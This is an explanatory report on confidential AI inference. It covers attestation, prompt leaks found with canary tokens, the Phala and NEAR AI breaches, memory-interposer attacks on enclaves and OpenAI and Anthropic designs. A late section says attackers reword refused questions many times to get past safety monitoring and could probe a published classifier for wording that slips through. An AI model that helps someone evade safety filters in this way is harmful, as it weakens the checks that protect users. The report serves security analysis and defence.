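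Running the management interface in an enclave would not have fixed this, because an attested program with the same flaw would have accepted the same unauthorized commands, and its attestation would still have been valid. It helps to require a second approval that the management interface cannot give, such as a signature with a key that only the customer holds.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

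Phala could find the June changes on its own machines, but a customer usually can't tell that a prompt has been copied. Dragos, an industrial security company, found a way to detect some of these thefts. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Anyone who used a token must have got it from the prompt, and the researchers could look up which prompt. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

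This test needs no help from the provider, and a provider cannot easily tell it from normal traffic. For the gateway that diverts 300 of every 1,000 requests, each planted key has a 0.3% chance of exposing whoever reads the diverted prompts if that reader tries only 1% of the keys in them. The chance that 1,000 planted keys all go unused is then 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The test misses a thief who never tries any keys, so it may undercount leaks. A used key shows which request leaked but not, by itself, which company on the path leaked it.

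The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three hosting providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. One attacker appears to have breached two of them, because keys from both were used on a single rented server. The providers handled Dragos's prompts alongside real ones, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied the real prompts too, according to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026).

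In the largest breach, the attacker must have copied the traffic roughly where it first reached the provider. During a few short periods in late October, Dragos sent this provider a couple of hundred Amazon keys, each in a single request. The attacker got all of them, including those in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. An enclave that contained only the model server would not have prevented this theft.

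In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers. Moore said that such a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The promise covers what the provider stores, but an intruder can copy a request while the provider is still processing it.

### Companies the customer never chose

Other prompts leaked without any break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers had turned on logging and were collecting the prompts they received. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to use them to log in to the researchers' servers.

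The same person tested several planted Amazon keys, including one that Dragos had never sent to the marketplace. Dragos had sent that key through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. They also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which would triple the length of a 500-token question.

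*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a news digest by the anoni.net community, explains that what happens to a prompt depends on the companies behind the service the customer calls. Its Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), cites Dragos as saying that every company along the way can see the full prompt and answer. The edition adds that a privacy setting binds only the company that receives the request.

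A prompt can also reach the company that developed the model. Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab, which it did not name, had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked for no data collection or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds. Prompts sent to American companies that host the lab's models triggered the same link-opening program, so the lab was receiving those prompts, or at least the links in them.

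People also read some of these prompts. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one, a secret link it contained appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, offered an innocent explanation for similar behavior on 24 November. Its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in a log and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. It said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders, apart from the visits to the links. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models,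 was more cautious and told users of three of those models to treat any secrets they had sent as leaked. Even if MiniMax's account is complete, its security log held data that customers had asked it not to keep.

An attested enclave would have helped with some of these leaks more than others:

| What Dragos found | What attestation could have changed |
|---|---|
| An intruder copied requests as they arrived | The copies would be unreadable if the client had encrypted to a key inside an enclave that the intruder had not entered |
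| A marketplace seller logged prompts | A client that requires an attestation would have refused the seller |
| A router forwarded prompts to an undisclosed company | Little, unless the router ran measured code with limits on its destinations, or the client encrypted past it |
| A seller added hidden text | A receipt from the model's enclave would contain a hash that didn't match the client's request |
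| A model's developer opened links in prompts | Little, unless reviewers had found the link-opening program in the measured code |

### What OpenRouter changed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) described the marketplace's response on 22 November. OpenRouter had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers, and withdrawn zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model). The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

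OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network paths for providers that pass requests on to third parties, and it wants assurances and validation before restoring an endpoint's status. This is better than relying on a provider's written policy, but customers still depend on OpenRouter to check. Customers who want only zero-retention endpoints also have to ask for them in the request or account settings. Opting out of training does not exclude providers that store prompts without training on them.

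Dragos recommends that customers themselves choose the companies behind a gateway and confirm that a privacy setting changes where their requests go. It also suggests planting canary tokens in their own traffic. For example, the lawyer's firm could put a key to an empty account in some of its contracts and treat any use of that key as a breach.

### Phala's monitoring dashboard and a development mode left on

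OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers by 1 December. Miller says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. They may not be the same three that Dragos found breached, since Dragos named none either, but Miller links Phala's breach to the study.

Phala lost most of its traffic because of the removal. Miller reports that OpenRouter had been sending it between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day over the previous month and sent none after 11 November. Phala's *Private Inference* reports 648,000 tokens for 11 November, about one second of traffic at the usual rate. The traffic had therefore stopped eight days before Moore published.

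Phala's models run only in enclaves, which should make copied traffic useless to an intruder. Citing Phala's incident report, Miller attributes the theft to a combination of two failures. The intruder got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave's protection, and reached a server running in a developer bypass mode, which meant the protection that should have kept them out was off. Miller thinks a properly used enclave would have stopped the theft.

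Developers may need such modes to test a program on a computer without enclave hardware, or to look inside a machine that keeps crashing. This does little harm as long as only test data goes through. In production, however, a server in a bypass mode gives the same answers as a protected one, so a customer can't detect the bypass from the answers alone.

A client that checks attestations has a better chance of detecting the wrong backend. A server outside an enclave has no valid attestation to present. If a server runs inside an enclave with relaxed protections, its measurement should differ from the production value, provided the measurement covers the relaxed setting. A client that accepts only production measurements and fails closed would refuse to use the server in either case.

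When a machine sits behind a gateway, the gateway has to reject development modes on the client's behalf. Phala's attested routing is meant to enforce this. An OpenRouter customer's connection ended at OpenRouter, so without a second layer of encryption the customer could not verify that any particular Phala machine had received the prompt.

Phala had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported production traffic passing through software left in a development bypass mode. Miller's registry had detected development versions of the operating system behind Phala's models in May, and Bednar found one on the gateway in August. These reports concern different components, and none establishes how the intruder got in. But they show that development software repeatedly reached machines that handled real prompts. An automatic check at deployment could have blocked it.

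The dashboard is harder to deal with because operators need one to see when a GPU is overheating or a model has stopped responding, and a single dashboard typically collects this data from many machines. Attesting it would show outsiders which program collects the data, but an intruder with a stolen staff password could still use that program. Limiting what the dashboard can receive and do would be safer. Apple's filter on PCC nodes lets out only log entries and metrics of types defined in advance. If the connection also carries no commands back to the machines, an intruder who takes over the dashboard gets temperatures and error counts but no prompts.

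### NEAR AI: the attested code was the way in

An intruder got into NEAR AI's enclave while it was switched on and running the approved software. The company uses SGLang, an open-source model server like vLLM. Besides answering ordinary requests, SGLang has control routes, which are addresses an administrator can use to change the running server, including one that updates the model's weights. NEAR AI's proxy in front of SGLang was supposed to keep outsiders away from these routes.

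Miller describes three weaknesses that an attacker combined between 6 and 8 November 2026 to run malicious code on an inference server. The proxy had a flaw that let an outside request through. NEAR AI's configuration files had never set the administrator password that SGLang expects on its control routes. The weight-update route could turn data sent to it into running code.

From there the attacker moved into the rest of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI published its incident report on 9 November, which confirms access to the following:

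- **Confidential requests.** On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as one server processed them, including those in confidential mode.
- **Account details.** The attacker downloaded names and email addresses of about 100 users, and for some of them plan and balance information, from a system behind a chat product that NEAR AI had already deprecated.
- **Agents.** The attacker took chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment that did not run in enclaves.
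- **Customer keys.** Two customers' API keys were exposed in logs.

NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached the conversations or files users had stored in the deprecated chat product. It revoked all sessions and administrator credentials, replaced its other credentials, and fixed SGLang on every inference server. The last two items on the list came from older systems and ordinary logs, and an intruder who enters through a company's best-protected machine can still look for less protected systems like these.

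A client that checked the affected server on 8 November would probably have found nothing wrong, because the break-in left the launch measurement unchanged and the key on the connection would still have belonged to a genuine enclave. End-to-end encryption would have protected the lawyer's contract only until it reached the machine the attacker had broken into. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing keeps out the operator and the host but does not protect against flaws in the software inside the enclave.

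Receipts might not have helped either. NEAR AI's model machines sign a hash of each request and answer, but it is unclear from the incident report whether the attacker could reach the signing key. An attacker with the key could have signed any answer. The weight-update route is also a problem for checks on the model's identity, because a server can load the right weights at start-up and then receive different ones through a control route, with no change to its launch measurement. Nobody has reported that this happened at NEAR AI, but a reviewer who wants to know which model answered has to confirm that such routes are closed.

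The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that, as of 10 November, NEAR AI had not given the SGLang flaw's public vulnerability ID, named the affected versions, or said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server on the day of the breach. Brave's browser assistant runs chats with the model GLM 5.3 Flash at NEAR AI, which had not said whether any of them went through that server. One of the configuration files without a password that Miller cites was for GLM 5.3 Flash, but this does not establish that the attacker reached a server running the model.

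### Reviewers saw the open route in August

NEAR AI publishes its configuration files, so outsiders could see that the password was missing. In August, teemoon, the company that reviews every NEAR AI software image, noted that SGLang's control routes did not require one. In September it added that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and requests from outside. In its own account of the incident, teemoon acknowledged that its audits had missed both steps of the attack chain: the flaw in the proxy and a control route that could run code.

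The reviews came close enough to identifying the attack to be useful. A reviewer could see that a second barrier was missing without discovering the whole attack chain, and setting a password would have blocked this attack at a control route even with the proxy flaw still there. But a published finding protects users only if the operator acts on it or clients refuse the software until someone does. The control route was still open about three months after teemoon's first note.

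Attackers can also read the public files, and they need only one working exploit chain, whereas a reviewer has to consider every route. Miller places the breach within a recent wave of AI-assisted exploits against inference providers. The defenders are mostly volunteers, and none of the private inference providers Miller knows of has a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders to report flaws) for this software. NEAR AI has since said it will analyze its inference software and the services around the enclave as rigorously as the enclave itself.

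After a fix, a client that pins measurements must add the repaired version to its list and delete the old one. Reviewers once accepted the vulnerable version, and enclaves running it still report a correct measurement, so a client that keeps it on the list would send a contract to any of them.

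## Proof of Cloud: checking which physical machine produced an attestation

The intruders at Phala and NEAR AI got in without attacking the processor. But someone who owns a server, or can open its case for a few minutes, can also attack the processor's protection using cheap parts. A client cannot rule this out from an attestation, which shows that the chip is genuine and what software it loaded, but not which building the chip is in.

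### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

The problem is older than confidential VMs. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) described it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a computer has loaded and signs the record. In what Parno called a cuckoo attack, malware on a user's computer passes the user's questions for the TPM to a second computer, which the attacker owns. The second computer's TPM is genuine and correctly reports clean software, so the user trusts the infected computer.

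Disconnecting the network doesn't prevent the attack. The attacker physically has the second TPM, so they can extract its private key and put a copy in the malware, which can then answer without contacting that TPM. Timing the answers doesn't work either, because a TPM took half a second or more to sign, with a lot of variation, and a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times in half a second. Parno concluded that someone the user trusts has to vouch for which chip is in which computer. A manufacturer could, for example, print a hash of the chip's identity on the case.

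Channel binding stops the simplest version of the attack because the client rejects evidence that belongs to another connection. Gu and colleagues, for example, tie the attestation to a one-time public value that the server contributes to each connection.

This fails if the enclave's connection key leaks, as the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues found on seven kinds of binding assume. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the weakness affected Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp and Contrast, a product of the security company Edgeless Systems. The weakness received a public vulnerability ID, CVE-2026-33697, and a high severity rating.

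Channel binding also doesn't protect a client that connects to an attacker's enclave. The client has a secure connection to a genuine chip running the right program, but the attacker can read that chip's memory.

### Four attacks on server memory

An enclave keeps most of its data in ordinary memory modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts whatever it writes there. Sakurai explains that on current servers this encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted bytes until the key changes. An observer can therefore learn something about the data by comparing encrypted values. Intel once sold a consumer version of SGX, its older type of enclave, that varied the encryption on every write and resisted such attacks. Intel has since discontinued it, partly because of the effect on performance.

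Four teams exploited weaknesses in memory encryption with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are the older and newer generations of server memory.

| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment and access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 | A $50 interposer | Read protected data; got a tampered AMD VM attested as genuine |
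| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX on DDR4 | Under $1,000 and under 45 minutes | Extracted a key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Under $1,000 and about 15 minutes | Extracted Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 | $159 in parts, one brief visit, and control of the host's software | Gave a tampered TDX VM the measurement of a trusted one |

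The Hacker News (2025) describes Battering RAM as a device that behaves normally until someone flips a switch. According to Keysight (2025), neither Battering RAM nor WireTap applied directly to DDR5 or to TDX, which most of the AI services described so far rely on. Within weeks, TEE.fail extended such attacks to both. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation, because that attestation is anchored in a confidential VM.

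The WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted machines. The TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX attestation with a nonsensical measurement, and Intel's verification procedure gave it the highest rating, "UpToDate". Both results appear in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 overview whose author works for Ritual, which builds a network of enclaves.

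In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) blocked selected writes to memory, so that the processor carried on with old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. On TDX's default setting, the researchers could also read another VM's memory. A stronger setting prevented that but did not stop them from forging the measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) points out that the earlier DDR5 device only observed memory traffic and had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice, and after one visit to the machine the attacker can do the rest through software.

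Intel and AMD do not intend their enclaves to withstand such attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail. The Ritual author writes that Intel took the same position and did not assign a vulnerability ID, and that a processor update cannot repair the memory encryption.

The exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud company's data center, where an attacker would have to get past guards and work on a live server, though De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to gain access even there. It is much less reasonable for a small host whose owner is the person the customer wants to keep out. The marketplace sellers that Dragos found on home internet connections would have had the physical access needed for an attack.

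Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor, the host program that runs the VMs, can read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, a second attack that exposes data in such VMs. Knowing that a machine is in a guarded building doesn't protect against either attack.

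### What a stolen attestation key undoes

An attacker can get an attestation key without breaking into the provider's data center, by buying a server and extracting its key at home. They can then use the key to sign attestations on any computer, and a client that accepts attestations from any genuine Intel chip will accept them.

Suppose the operator who diverts 300 of every 1,000 requests has such a key. It can now forge an attestation for the cheap server, which has no enclave, and every check described so far passes:

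| Check | Why the forged attestation passes |
|---|---|
| Pinned measurement, including measured weights | The operator copies the approved value from the public log |
| Fresh random number | The operator signs new numbers on demand |
| Channel binding | The operator puts in the key of the cheap server's own connection |
| Encryption to an attested key | The client encrypts to a key that the operator made |
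| Signed receipts | The operator also made the key that signs them |
| A gateway's check of the next machine | The gateway runs the same checks and gets the same results |

The client ends up with 1,000 valid receipts, as it did with the attested program that only forwarded requests. Reviewers could catch that program by reading its source code, but that doesn't work here because the source code is fine and the cheap server isn't running it. Statistical tests on the answers still work because they don't rely on the hardware.

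The thief cannot hide which chip the stolen key came from, because Intel's certificate for the key contains an identifier unique to the processor, and changing it would invalidate Intel's signature. A client with a list of the chips in known data centers can therefore reject a forgery made with a key from any other chip. The thief would have to get a key from a machine on the list, which means getting past the data center's physical security. Apple's ledger of its Google Cloud machines relies on the same idea. It is difficult to decide who should draw up the list.

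### Witnesses who inspect machines

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" to mean any cryptographic proof that a confidential workload runs on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure. An alliance of companies, including Phala, uses the same name for a registry of machines that its members have inspected.

iExec's *Proof of Cloud* and zkVerify (2025), both published by alliance members, describe the enrollment:

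1. Members hold an inspection ceremony to confirm that a machine is in a professional data center, with guards and biometric locks.
2. They send the machine random challenges and verify its TDX attestations on the spot, using scripts prepared in advance to avoid mistakes.
3. They compare hashes of their results and exchange files for a later audit.
4. Several independent members sign off, and the registry records the machine's hardware identifier with its location.

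A client verifies an attestation as usual, then looks up the attestation's identifier in the registry. The client has to trust that the witnesses matched the identifier to the machine they saw, that the data center has kept attackers out since, and that nobody has moved the machine. Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest witness. But members that sell services on these machines share an interest in getting them listed, so a witness with no such business would be more convincing.

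When the Ritual author reviewed the registry, only human inspection, the first of three planned levels, was running. The alliance's website could check individual attestations, but the public could not query the permanent log of machines that the charter promised. Inspection is also slow. zkVerify reported on a ceremony in December 2025 and said a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks. At five machines per ceremony, a fleet of 10,000 would need 2,000 ceremonies.

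### Letting the cloud company vouch for its machines

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), the academic scheme, uses evidence from the cloud company instead of witnesses. *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 post on the forum of the blockchain research company Flashbots, used the phrase "proof of cloud" for a cloud provider's statement that an enclave runs in its facilities. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a protocol in *Proof of Cloud*. Miller, who runs the registry of private inference services, co-wrote the paper.

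In DCEA the client receives two signed documents, the usual attestation from the processor and a second one based on a TPM that the cloud company has certified. The stricter version is for bare-metal servers, which a customer rents whole and runs with their own hypervisor. Enrollment has four steps:

1. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM of a server in its data center.
2. When the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT records hashes of the hypervisor and of a virtual TPM, a software version for the VMs to use, in the hardware TPM.
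3. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those hashes have the approved values. The hardware TPM signs a hash of the new public key.
4. The confidential VM puts a hash of the same public key in its own attestation.

The client sends a random number and checks that both documents contain it. It follows one chain of signatures to Intel and the other to the cloud company. It then confirms that the key named in the VM's attestation signed the TPM document, and that both documents report the same start-up software.

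These comparisons address what Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match attack. The attacker runs the VM at home and forwards only the TPM requests to a real cloud server, so the documents are genuine but come from different machines. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, DCEA prevents this even if the attacker controls all the host software.

One of those assumptions is that nobody can forge a hardware signature, but someone with a stolen attestation key can. A thief could apparently rent a real cloud server to get the TPM document, then forge the processor's attestation to match it. Comparing the software hashes wouldn't expose the forgery because, as the paper acknowledges, two servers with the same software produce the same hashes. To protect against stolen keys, the client would also have to look up the processor's identifier in a list from the cloud company.

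Unlike a list of machines, DCEA checks which hypervisor the host is running. This matters because some attacks on confidential VMs need only a modified hypervisor. But DCEA doesn't yet work on AMD's chips, where Mior applies, because SEV-SNP has no registers for recording software that loads after launch.

Clients have to trust Intel, the TPM's maker and the cloud company, though they only have to trust the cloud company to guard its machines and issue honest certificates. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This argument is persuasive for Google but less so for a small host with few customers to lose. In a second version, for ordinary rented VMs, the cloud company also runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM, so clients have to trust it more.

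The complete check took about 0.6 seconds: 0.3 for the virtual TPM, 0.05 for the TDX attestation on Google Cloud, and 0.2 to compare them. DCEA exists only as a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of the five providers compared that fully supported both versions. Wider use depends on cloud companies issuing the TPM certificates. The Proof of Cloud alliance plans to use DCEA for its second level but had not deployed it at the time of the Ritual review.

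### Looking up a chip in Google's registry

A simpler check is already available for Google's machines. The Ritual author complained that anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it "in my basement lab", and get a TDX attestation that looked just like one from Google. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry that lets clients check for this. The client takes the processor's identifier from the certificate in the attestation and requests the matching record. In Google's example, the record gives the location as us-central1 and says that Google last renewed the machine's attestation certificates on 17 February 2026. If Google has no record of the chip, the attestation may come from a machine that isn't Google's.

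The attestation also contains a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the VM's number, so a client that knows those three values can tell one VM from another. This would help a law firm that has to show where a contract was processed. Google's tool reads the values from a service inside the cloud, so an outside client would need to get them from the operator.

Flashbots has added the registry lookup to its verification software. Flashbots would prefer a method that any hosting company could use, and Intel has proposed one called Platform Ownership Endorsements. The owner of a machine signs a certificate containing the machine's identifier, and the client compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. The Ritual author found that Intel had not yet released the tools, but by September Sakurai was describing the feature as part of Intel's attestation software.

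Intel's method covers only Intel chips. Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a TDX check. If a machine is sold or compromised, its owner can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai has published the code, but tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

All these lists can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest data center could move a listed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the list. An insider who extracts the key from a listed machine would also pass. In both cases, a client could refuse the machine only if it knew about the theft.

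### When the verifier accepts a forgery

All these checks also depend on the program that performs them. CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-22696* (January 2026) describes a flaw in dcap-qvl, Phala's open-source library for verifying Intel attestations. The flaw could let an attacker pass off a forged attestation without extracting a key from any chip.

On Intel's machines, an enclave called the Quoting Enclave signs attestations for the other enclaves. Intel publishes a signed description of the genuine Quoting Enclave. A verifier has to check Intel's signature on that description, then check that the enclave that signed the attestation matches the description. The library did neither check properly, so an attacker could write their own description and sign an attestation with their own enclave, and the library would accept both. The flaw received a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

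The developers also corrected how the library compared security versions. A machine has several components, each with its own version number, and all of them must be recent enough. The old code compared the machine's list of versions with the list of minimums only at the first place where they differed. If the minimums were 2 and 5, a machine with versions 3 and 1 would pass, because 3 is more than 2 and the code never checked the second component.

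Unlike the weakness in memory encryption, this one has a software fix, in version 0.3.9. Every program that includes the library needs the new version, and that may apply to attested gateways that use it to check the next machine. Clients would then have to drop the old gateway release from their lists, as with NEAR AI's vulnerable software. The gateway's old receipts might also record a backend as "verified" when the library had missed a forgery. Customers can recheck the original hardware evidence with the corrected library only if they saved it along with the receipt.

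## OpenAI and Anthropic: confidential inference for closed models, and evidence for outside auditors

Most of the checks in the previous cases depend on someone reading source code or hashing published weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights and serving code of their main models secret, so a customer who received a valid attestation could have nothing to compare it with. Both companies are working on confidential inference anyway. Anthropic published a design in June 2025, and OpenAI began testing a service with a few customers in November 2026.

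### Anthropic's design decrypts the request twice

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* summarizes a longer report that the company wrote with Pattern Labs, a security firm. Anthropic wants to protect its weights from thieves as well as its users' data. It calls the design a sketch of early research and doesn't promise a product. A request would travel like this:

1. The request arrives at Anthropic already encrypted.
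2. An API server decrypts it, turns the text into tokens, does most of the other processing, and encrypts it again.
3. The inference server passes the encrypted request to a small program, the trusted loader, which runs in a separate virtual machine.
4. The loader decrypts the request, has an accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) run the model, and encrypts the answer.
5. The answer goes back through the API server to the customer.

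Anthropic describes an attestation for the loader. The API server also handles the readable text, and Anthropic calls its security equally important but doesn't cover it in the post. Without similar protection, that server could divert requests like the gateway in the example that diverts 300 of 1,000, because it could send a copy anywhere before encrypting the request again.

Once a request leaves the API server, a keyserver limits which machines can decrypt it. The loader's machine has a TPM, the security chip that Parno's attack targeted, which measures each stage of start-up. The keyserver releases decryption keys only if the measurements show reviewed code with debugging turned off. Anthropic's software can still choose among the machines that have keys. An Apple device makes a similar check itself before it sends a request, but in Anthropic's design the customer makes no check and receives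 no evidence.

Anthropic is exploring a version in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers. If the loader needed a key from one of those parties, Anthropic could not approve a new program on its own.

Two more gaps make it harder to verify which backend answered. First, not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Second, the loader is designed to run any program signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. This lets engineers update a model without changing the loader, but the loader's measurement would presumably be the same for a large model and a small one. An auditor would also need a record of which program and weights the loader had received.

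*OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for running language models in standard enclaves, criticizes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. The criticism is fair. Without an implementation, nobody can yet test whether the API server would get the same protection as the loader.

### OpenAI's Private Inference and Cohere's outside verifier

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced customer tests on 25 November. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts and answers in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments", whose security outsiders can verify. OpenAI's product page lists the service as an alpha version and gives no price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026).

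The request should therefore become readable only inside an attested machine. However, the reported announcements don't specify who checks the attestation, what that person or program checks it against, or which component chooses the machine. They also don't specify whether login, billing or filtering happens before the text enters the enclave. A customer in the test would want to know all of this before sending a contract.

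Faisal reports that OpenAI is still adding the confidential hardware it needs for a wider release. When that hardware is at capacity, a request can wait, fail, or run on an ordinary server. Running it on an ordinary server would break OpenAI's promise, so customers need software that fails closed, or at least a record of which kind of machine answered.

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, names an outside verifier, so it doesn't have to judge its own hardware. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs a model in a confidential VM on Intel or AMD processors. Intel Trust Authority, the service that NEAR AI added in August, examines the evidence and confirms that the VM's encryption key belongs to that environment. The customer can check the result before sending any data. But as with NEAR AI, Intel verifies only the machine, not the program or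 the weights.

### Giving meaning to a hash that nobody can rebuild

If OpenAI published the expected measurement of its private service, the lawyer's app could check that the running program matched it, but not whether that program kept a copy of every contract. *OpenPcc* makes this objection to Google's Private AI Compute, which has closed source code and offers no binary for inspection, whereas Apple at least publishes binaries.

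Somebody with access to the code therefore has to vouch for the hash. An outside reviewer could read the source at the company's offices, build the program there, confirm that its hash matches the published measurement, and sign a statement. The customer then has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and needs a new statement whenever the program changes, which may be every week.

The weights need different treatment, because a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. A hash of secret weights can still link two events. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes earlier work on attestable audits, in which an enclave runs a safety test so that outsiders can verify which model was tested. If the test report and the receipt for the lawyer's answer contain the same hash of the weights, the lawyer knows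 that the tested model produced the answer, provided the receipt's code is sound. Nobody outside the company has to see the weights. When the company updates the model, the hash no longer matches the one in the report, and somebody has to test the new version to restore the link.

### Safety filters have to read the text too

OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse in the requests they receive, and some misuse only shows up across many requests. For example, an attacker may reword a refused question hundreds of times, or split a task between accounts. To detect this, the monitoring system needs access to earlier requests, which is hard to reconcile with zero data retention.

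Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic announced an alternative called EFS in September. The data stays in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, and automated monitoring sends its findings to the customer without an Anthropic employee reading the text. Anthropic planned to make EFS generally available later in the autumn.

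OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer's keys can decrypt. Automated software looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the text when appealing a decision. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

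Both systems control who can read the stored text. But the monitoring software still has to read it, and customer-held keys don't show which program uses the decrypted text or where that program runs. OpenAI promised a white paper with the technical details of its system, and Miller cites a white paper from OpenAI as a forerunner of the November test.

OpenAI's Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve both safety and privacy. This requires running the safety filter on a protected machine too, because the operator could read every prompt if the filter ran on an ordinary server in front of the enclave. Anthropic suggests that its loader might someday require a signature from a safety classifier before running the model. The classifier could sign a hash of the prompt, and the loader would refuse any prompt whose hash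 had no signature. A gateway then couldn't skip the safety check, though the classifier would need its own attested enclave to keep the prompt private.

The alerts themselves reveal some information. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give the number of categories, but if there were 20, each with five levels of severity, an alert could take 100 values, or about 6.6 bits. A dishonest program would need 20 alerts to leak a 128-bit encryption key, and the customer would probably notice. A badly chosen category is a bigger risk, because a single alert in a category such as "discusses an unannounced merger" would give away the secret.

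Somebody therefore has to review the classifier, but publishing it could let attackers practice against it until they found wording that got through. The classifier may also need a fix within hours of a new attack, and an outside reviewer may need days to approve the new measurement.

### What regulators could require

A client's checks depend on data only the client has, such as the random number it chose and the exact bytes it sent. A regulator who asks in March about an answer from January has neither, and so needs records made at the time that their maker couldn't have rewritten since.

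*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered. It rates running models in attested enclaves as "near-term", meaning that the technology exists but companies would need roughly two to three years to build it into their products. Ansari attributes the delay to the companies' product decisions. The ratings are informed judgments, and a second person who rated seven of the 20 methods agreed exactly on five.

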